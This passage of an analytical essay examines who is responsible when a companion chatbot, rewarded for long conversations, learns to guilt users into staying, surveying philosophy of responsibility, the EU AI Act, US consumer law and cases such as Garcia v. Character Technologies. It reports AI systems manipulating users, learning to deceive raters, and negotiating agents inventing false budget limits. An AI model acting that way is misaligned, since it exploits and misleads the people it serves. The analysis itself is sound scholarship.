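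Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary between relationships. This explains why the reproach seems worse than the radio song that makes a listener feel guilty about her mother. The company sells the user an evening's conversation, and under that arrangement she can reasonably expect to be free to end the conversation. The company can break those terms by neglect as well as on purpose.

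### Intending, foreseeing and failing to check

Suppose the company also rents its companion to a care home, which puts it on tablets for the residents. The candidates to answer a reproach are now the designer who chose conversation length as the score, the company, the care home that operates the software, and the software itself.

Someone can foresee an outcome without intending it, as when a person bombs a plane only for the insurance money, knowing the passengers will die. Someone who neither intends nor foresees an outcome is still at fault for not checking if she had a reason to check and could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise her ignorance is innocent.

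The people in the farewell case at first intended longer conversations and did not foresee the guilt. Suppose an analyst then reports that the reproaches are lengthening conversations and that users dislike them. If the directors leave the reproaches in place because retraining is expensive, they foresee the guilt but don't aim at it. If they keep them because they lengthen conversations, they are using guilt as a means, and so are manipulating their users in the ordinary sense. The chatbot might send exactly the same messages before and after the report.

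| Who | What they did | What they could be to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chose the score and never asked how the chatbot would raise it | Failing to check, if she had the time and authority |
| Company before the report | Never read its chatbot's goodbyes | Failing to check |
| Company after the report | Left the reproaches because retraining was expensive | Knowingly letting users feel guilty |
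| Company after the report | Kept the reproaches because they lengthened conversations | Manipulating its users |
| Care home | Trusted the brochure and heard no complaints | Little or nothing |
| Chatbot | Produced the reproach | Nothing, if it intends and understands nothing |

The care home would have more to answer for if a nurse noticed that residents were missing supper because the companion seemed upset. The home can't retrain the model, but it can collect the tablets residents use to talk to it. Responsibility depends on what someone could have done as well as on what they knew.

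### The responsibility gap

Responsibility is hard to assign when everyone was innocently ignorant. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines make such cases common. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating instructions. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

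Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it can't predict what the lift will do that morning.

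A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so even a careful maker can't remove them all in advance without stopping it from learning. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap and doesn't think giving up such machines is a realistic way to avoid it.

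The company's excuse is weaker for the reproach than for these examples because the chatbot succeeded at what it was designed to do, which was to keep conversations long, whereas the lift failed to keep waiting times short. A designer may be unable to predict which mistakes a learning system will make on the way to its target, but she can consider how it might reach that target. Guilt is a familiar way to keep people from leaving, so she could have considered that the chatbot might use it.

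### Does negligence close the gap?

A critic of Matthias can accept that nobody controlled the particular sentence but argue that responsibility doesn't require such control. A man who lets off fireworks beside a dry field can't tell where each spark will land, but he can decide not to light them. Similarly, the company chose what to reward, whether to test the result and whether to release it. If it took an unreasonable risk in any of these choices, it is to blame for negligence, and there is no responsibility gap.

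Matthias comes close to granting this in a note, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning about their dangers. He treats this as a separate point because a safer system might not have been available. That defence is weak for a companion app, because the company could have scored the chatbot on whether users said the next morning that they were glad of the conversation, or left goodbyes out of the training.

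Checking can also take little work. Suppose the chatbot answers 3 per cent of goodbyes with a reproach. Someone who read the replies to 200 randomly chosen goodbyes would have about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.97²⁰⁰) of finding no reproaches. What a company ought to look for also depends on what people already know. The first firm to train a companion on conversation length might have been surprised by the result. A firm that did the same after De Freitas and colleagues published their audit of companion apps would have much less excuse.

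But the negligence argument doesn't cover reproaches too rare for careful testing to find. If the chatbot reproached only one user in 10,000, the same reader would miss it 98 times out of 100, and would have to read about 30,000 goodbyes for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A company that tested carefully and found nothing wasn't negligent, but the user who got the reproach feels just as guilty.

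Two equally careless companies could also get different results by luck, if one's chatbot learned to reproach users and the other's learned only to give useful storm warnings. If carelessness is the whole fault, the companies are equally to blame, yet only the first has users with a grievance. So a user who is reproached can blame the company for running the risk, but perhaps can't blame anyone for the reproach itself in the way she would blame a person who wrote it.

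One could try to connect the two by defining an algorithm as manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour, a possibility the encyclopedia mentions. Under that definition, if two identical chatbots sent the same message to the same woman, only the one with the careless designer would be manipulative. It seems more natural to decide first what the message did to her and then ask how careful the designer was.

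### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that far too many people are responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it affected. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong.

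Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would be insulting the child's parents. They are entitled to hear how it happened and that he was driving carefully, even if his answer is only that he did his best and it wasn't enough. He supports this by arguing that a duty doesn't vanish when someone fails to achieve its purpose, just as a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow.

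He applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that crashes because its software misreads a gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Both the engineer and the owner must answer for it, and neither is less responsible because the other is responsible too.

Kiener's account works well for the user who got the one reproach in 10,000. She may not want anyone punished, but she can reasonably object if the company replies that the model "just does that sometimes". Whether the account refutes Matthias is less clear. He worried about holding people responsible for what they couldn't control, and Kiener offers a kind of responsibility that doesn't need control, so both could be right about the kind they have in mind. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly locate the problem in how we think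 about responsibility rather than in the technology.

Kiener's condition also depends on who had a duty to guard against what. An engineer who worked only on the payment screen had no duty to protect users from guilt, so she doesn't answer for it. And if a company never gives anyone the job of reading goodbyes, each employee can say it wasn't her job. The duty must then belong to the company itself, or to whoever decides how it divides up its work. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that the responsibility gap comes down either to the old problem of many hands or to whether a collective can be responsible.

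### Many harmless acts

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) argues that many acts that are neutral or negligible alone can together amount to something good or evil. He compares this to two people pooling what they know. One knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and the other knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has it until they share this.

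Most of what people do has effects too small to matter morally, so Floridi imagines a threshold that an effect must cross to count. Several acts that are each too small to cross it can do so together. His detailed examples are of good results. One is a bank card that gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 its holders spent. Along with the card's other payments, this raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. For a bad result he mentions the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from something they share. Because the agents involved may be mindless, he judges the outcome by what happens to those it affects.

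The reproach could have come about like this, with no obvious wrongdoer. An engineer chose conversation length as the measure because it was easy to track. A manager asked for a 5 per cent increase by the summer. A tester checked for swearing and dangerous advice, as instructed. Thousands of earlier users stayed an extra minute because it felt rude to go, and each of them slightly strengthened the software's habit that later kept someone else awake.

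Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, points out that people with different intentions can together cause something none of them intended. If responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible for that result. He proposes that everyone who helped to cause it is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they weren't involved. The idea comes partly from strict liability in law and partly from how programmers train neural networks, by working back from an error in the output to the connections that contributed to it.

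Floridi illustrates the proposal with two Dutch court cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court held all three riders responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. Boats on one river could lie three abreast but not four. In 1931, the court held only the owner of the fourth boat responsible, since it was much harder for the other three to move.

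He concedes that the default can be unfair, but answers that some evils are tragic and that, in other cases, people will know the rule in advance and watch one another. The aim is to prevent harm more than to punish anyone. This differs greatly from his earlier distinction between accountability and responsibility, because he now treats an agent that is a source of the harm as open to blame, at least until it shows otherwise.

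Oddly, the default would start by holding the earlier users in the farewell case, who stayed out of politeness, fully responsible for the reproach along with the chatbot, because they helped to cause it. Those users couldn't have known that their behavior would be used as training data, and they couldn't change the score. The boats are a better precedent than the cyclists. Floridi suggests that responsibility could vary with people's ability to avoid the bad outcome, and by that standard most of it belongs to those who could change what training rewarded. This leads to much the same result as the negligence argument, except that the company has to explain itself without the user first having to prove that it was careless.

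### Would calling the software a manipulator protect its makers?

If the chatbot is the manipulator, a company might be tempted to blame it as it would a badly behaved employee who has since left. When the user asks who will answer for her evening, the company could reply that the model did it and that they were as shocked as she was.

As Floridi replied earlier, finding the source of a harm doesn't settle who is to blame for it. When a dog bites a postman, saying that the dog bit him doesn't clear the owner who left the gate open. Identifying the dog is how people find the owner. Similarly, once an investigator establishes that training produced the reproach, she knows to ask who chose the score and who read the results.

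That is logically correct, but it doesn't settle how people will use the words. People know that dogs have owners and what owners are supposed to do. Jongepier and Klenk observe that with online manipulation it is often unclear who manipulated us, and that people tend to respond with confusion or fatigue rather than the anger they would feel toward a person. A company can benefit from that confusion without lying to anyone.

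Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less once there were victims, which suggests when blaming the software might work as an excuse. If the same is true of chatbots, "the model did it" would be a weaker excuse after a death than after a user lost twenty minutes of sleep. Companion apps can cause many such small harms, and few users will complain about any one of them.

Refusing to call software a manipulator wouldn't stop a company from making excuses, since it could just as easily say "it was a glitch", which suggests an accident nobody could have prevented. "The chatbot manipulated you because we rewarded it for keeping you here" is more honest than either "it was a glitch" or "the chatbot manipulated you", and it tells the user what to ask the company to change. The reason matters more than the word "manipulated", because a company that leaves it out identifies the source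 of the influence but omits its own part in it.

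## How does the law treat influence by software that may intend nothing?

Courts have to decide cases, and regulators whom to fine, whether or not philosophers agree that software can intend anything. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems and has applied since 2 February 2025. In the United States and Singapore, judges and legal scholars have mostly adapted older rules about contracts, products and misleading trade.

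### The European ban, phrase by phrase

The EU's executive explains the ban in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. It applies only if four conditions all hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
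- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition specifies who can break the law. In the farewell case, the company that supplies the chatbot or the care home that gives it to residents could do so, but the chatbot itself could not.

The next two conditions apply to different things. "Purposefully" describes the technique and seems to require intention, while "or the effect" describes what the technique does to behaviour and seems not to require it. A lawyer for the company could therefore accept that an effect on behaviour is enough and still insist that somebody must have chosen the technique because it was manipulative. Suppose a designer writes guilt-inducing goodbyes to make a character more realistic, with no wish to change what users do. On this strict reading, the ban could cover her lines because of their effect, but it could not cover the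 reproach that came from training, because nobody chose to use guilt.

The European Commission rejects the strict reading. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to control behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, or if the technique "objectively" aims to do so. It also says that the provider, the deployer or the system itself can have the objective of distorting behaviour. It does not explain how software comes to have an objective, beyond noting that the Act's definition of an AI system mentions implicit objectives.

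Calling the reproach deceptive might avoid the problem. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers false or misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. "I'll be alone" could qualify if the chatbot cannot be lonely. The company could reply that "purposefully" may grammatically apply to "deceptive" as well.

The impairment must also be substantial. Authorities normally assess this for an average member of the group a system affects, though they can consider a particular person if the influence is highly personalised. The reproach in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment added only 27 seconds, so it would be hard to say that it substantially impaired the average user's judgement.

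The farewell case most clearly falls short of the ban's harm requirement. The European Commission's factors include how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One person losing twenty minutes would not qualify, even if the designer had planned the reproach. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide, which is the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. The other is more engaging because it seems human, but it falls outside the ban as long as it isn't likely to do serious harm.

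Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not protect people simply because they are lonely, since anyone can be lonely. The Commission says exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Techniques that nobody chose

The European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may have learned to manipulate people because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating human raters earned it better scores. It may also have learned to deceive people because deception improved its performance.

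These examples include both a line copied from novels and a line that training reinforced. Only the reinforced line is there because of its effect on users, so Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition separates the two. The Commission does not need that distinction because it is trying to prevent harm, which either line can cause.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". A reproach that appears once in 10,000 goodbyes might qualify, but a habit that training reinforced probably would not. Because the exception requires precautions, whether it covers a technique depends partly on how careful the provider was. That makes sense for deciding which providers to fine, though it is an odd way to define manipulation.

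The Act's preamble also discusses intention. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control, and that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. A regulator who relies on "the effect", one of the two alternatives in the ban, doesn't have to prove an intention to distort behaviour. The company's lawyer could argue that the recital's first remark would be pointless if that intention never mattered, but it does matter under the other alternative, "the objective".

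The Commission uses the same remark to explain what a provider must foresee. For example, a provider may be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in her personal life unrelated to the system. So the ban probably covers an unprompted technique if the provider could reasonably have foreseen significant harm and did too little to prevent it.

The answer can only be "probably" because the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. In *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), Radel-Cormann describes the guidelines as non-binding. The European Commission approved a draft on 4 February 2025, which would apply only after formal adoption, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). The website Deceptive Patterns dates the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*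 (2025) to 29 July 2025. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and a company accused over a technique that nobody chose would cite this in its defence.

### Amendment and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but seems to have left the ban on manipulation unchanged. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, one on sexually explicit content made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. According to an independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing that was already in force.

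On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public in the first two months of enforcement. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

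Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a new online tool for doing so. A fine would not compensate the user, who would have to seek damages under national law or the EU's rules on defective products. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove that a system caused harm, but later withdrew it.

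European consumer law may suit the farewell case better than the AI Act does, because consumer law does not require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. An authority would first have to accept that staying in an app is such a decision.

### Two criticisms of the ban

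Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for leaving key terms undefined. That draft already contained the phrases "purposefully manipulative" and "the objective to or the effect". They proposed to identify purposeful manipulation by the first three of Carroll and colleagues' dimensions: an incentive to influence people, intent and covertness. They judged intent by behaviour, using conditions much like Ashton's.

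Franklin and colleagues' proposal would give "purposefully" a meaning that investigators could test. But it handles the farewell case badly, because their summary of the test requires the action to be highly covert, and the user can see that the chatbot is making her feel guilty. They do mention guilt trips as a case in which relying on covertness can backfire. The final Act handles this case better because its preamble includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

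Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to protect preferences as well as behaviour. Over several months, an AI companion might lead a user to prefer its company to her friends', without any one conversation leading to a harmful decision. If she then stops answering her friends' calls, it may be hard to say which conversation was responsible. Legislators kept the reference to behaviour, although the European Commission says a distortion can include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

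In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) also worries about chatbots that imitate a user's emotional state, a danger he calls the danger of mirrors. Such a chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He recognises that the Act covers cumulative harms, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind.

The difficulty is mostly in proving that the software caused the harm. Suppose a man talks to an AI companion every night for a year, loses his job in the sixth month and is severely depressed by the twelfth. The provider can say that losing his job explains his depression, and the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider couldn't foresee. Researchers could compare thousands of users to find out whether the companion makes depression more likely, but that wouldn't show whether it caused his.

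Krook also doubts that disclosure is enough. EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as automated since August 2026, but people can become attached to something they know is a machine. He cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust. The user in the farewell case already knew she was talking to a machine, so a label would not have given her any new information.

### Judging the conduct by an objective standard

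Lawyers can avoid asking what software intends by judging its behaviour against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for people, and want to hold the people and companies that use these programs to standards such as reasonable care.

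One reason for an objective standard, which doesn't require proof of intent, is that a company could otherwise escape liability by replacing people with software. Suppose a firm pays someone to chat to lonely customers, and he makes them feel guilty whenever they try to leave. If the firm is liable only because he intended this, it might not be liable when a chatbot does the same job.

American law already has such a rule for misleading trade. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer-protection agency, can treat a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In the farewell case, it would have to show that reasonable users were likely to believe, at least in part, that the chatbot would be lonely. The company would answer that it sells the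 product as software and that no reasonable user believes software gets lonely. The agency could also argue that the practice is unfair because it causes substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid. A small harm to very many people can be substantial, but users could have avoided this one by closing the app.

The user herself could not sue under that federal rule, though state consumer laws may let her sue. She could also sue for negligence or defective design. To prove defective design, she would have to show that the company could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. One alternative might be a chatbot scored on whether users are glad of the conversation the next morning. Her main difficulty would be that her loss is small, because courts are generally reluctant to award damages for brief distress and a late night.

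This approach gives her a realistic way to complain, but it treats the reproach as a product defect, like a faulty plug. She can establish that the company sold something unreasonably risky without establishing that anyone or anything manipulated her. That may not matter for compensation, although it may not be the answer she wanted.

### Borrowing a programmer's state of mind

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew or intended. If a program acted for that party, a court can look for a person whose knowledge or intent it can assess instead. Singapore's courts did this in *Quoine v B2C2*, a cryptocurrency dispute that reached the Court of Appeal in 2020.

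B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. When a fault left the exchange with almost no other offers, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price. This defence depended partly on what B2C2 had known about the mistake, but no one at B2C2 had been watching the trades.

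The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had included a very high price in case the program lacked market data, but he hadn't known that anyone would accept it by mistake, so the defence failed. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, which is closer to an objective standard.

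The courts relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. That made it sensible to treat what it did as following from the programmer's decisions. This reasoning fits the companion chatbot much less well. Its designer knew nothing about the use of guilt when she chose the score, so if a court looked at her knowledge at that point, a claim that required knowledge would fail.

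The user would have a stronger case if the company later received an analyst's report about the reproaches. She could then try to prove that the directors knew about them and kept them. American courts have sometimes gone further and added together what several of a company's employees knew, as Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). One employee might know that the score rewards long conversations, and another that people stay when they feel guilty, although neither sees the connection. It seems a stretch to conclude from this that the company knew its chatbot was using guilt.

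A related doctrine, wilful blindness, treats someone as knowing a fact if she was aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This could apply to a manager who hears rumours about the goodbyes and tells staff not to read them, but not to one who never thought about the goodbyes. Borrowing a person's state of mind is therefore least effective against the companies that paid the least attention.

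### Treating the conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay propose treating some of a system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without claiming that the system has a mind. They point out that courts already infer intentions from conduct and attribute them to companies. Someone who signs a contract as a joke can be bound by it if the other party reasonably takes him seriously.

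They distinguish three layers of legal questions: status, or whether something is a legal person with rights and duties; attribution, or whose intention or responsibility the law recognises; and governance, or practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. A court could settle attribution without making the chatbot a legal person. The company would then pay, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does at work. They reject legal personhood for AI partly because it could shift blame away from the people in control.

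They suggest five factors for deciding whether to treat behaviour as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own means;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design led people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it.

The first three fit the farewell case quite well. Nobody told the chatbot to use guilt, and its character encourages users to trust it. To show the chatbot's persistence, the user would need evidence that it tried other ways of delaying her when a reproach failed.

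The last two factors aren't evidence of an intention, because a system doesn't become more purposeful when nobody can explain it or when a child is using it. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors "do not establish intent metaphysically" and only justify treating behaviour as intentional for a given purpose. But then "intentional" partly means that the law has good reason to hold the company liable, and a jury may take it to mean that the system actually had an intention.

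To support the persistence factor, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a web server and repeatedly broke things it needed. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different task. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They invented budget limits and costs, although no one had told them to deceive. A coding agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so the results need independent checking.

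The experiments are more useful as evidence about the companies than about the agents. If agents commonly invent facts to win a negotiation, a company that uses one has less excuse for not expecting it. This matters in criminal law, where Gervais and Nay oppose attributing guilt to software and respond to the responsibility gap by asking whether the people who released a system consciously ignored a serious risk.

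They also consider a chatbot that maximises "session time" by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, which is almost the same as the farewell case. They call the resulting harm "the successful execution of the design goal". But the goal was longer conversations, and guilt was one way to reach it, so reaching the goal doesn't show that the designers intended the harm. If a restaurant tells a courier to deliver faster and he does so by driving through a red light, the restaurant didn't intend him to do that, though it may still have to pay for the accident.

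The proposal to call the reproach intentional would help the user little if carelessness is enough for liability. It would help her more if her claim requires intention, as fraud usually does, or if she wants the extra damages that American courts can award for deliberate wrongdoing.

### What the user would have to prove

The table applies these approaches to the original farewell case, before anyone at the company knew about the reproaches.

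| Approach | What she would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| European ban | A manipulative or deceptive technique substantially impaired her decision and was likely to cause significant harm | Twenty minutes is not significant harm |
| Objective standard: deceptive practice | The reproach was likely to mislead a reasonable user about something important | She knew it was a chatbot |
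| Objective standard: negligence or defective design | The company failed to take reasonable care, or a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and this caused her loss | Her loss is very small |
| Borrowed state of mind | Someone at the company knew about the use of guilt, or intended it | Nobody did |
| Attributed intention | The chatbot's behaviour was purposeful enough to count as intentional for her claim, and the company answers for it | Courts have not adopted the test |

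She would probably lose under all of them. Three of the five difficulties don't depend on whether the chatbot intended anything. A user who suffered serious harm would have a much stronger case.

### The case against Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the death case that Gervais and Nay discuss in most detail. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. According to the complaint, he had withdrawn from people around him, and the chatbot did not direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His mother sued for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She did not have to claim that the chatbot meant to harm him, because her case was about how the company had designed and released it.

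The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creativity and that its output was protected speech. In 2025, the court let the case proceed. Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court considered the chatbot's design and the foreseeable risk that users would become dependent, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

They warn against reading too much into the ruling, but in several footnotes they describe the court as "finding" that the design fostered dependence. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The court had not found that the design made the boy dependent or caused his death.

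In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case that Gervais and Nay also discuss, an American appeals court held that a platform's recommendations can be its own expression. The claim concerned TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The ruling meant TikTok could not rely on a law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The ruling also makes it harder for a company to say that its algorithm acted alone. But if an algorithm's output is the company's own expression, the company may claim constitutional protection for it as speech, as Character Technologies did.

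In July 2025 the Florida court refused to certify its ruling for an early appeal. In January 2026 the boy's mother and the defendants Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. Lawyers in later cases can cite the 2025 ruling to show that such a claim may go forward, but a settlement means the court will not decide whether the chatbot's design caused the death.
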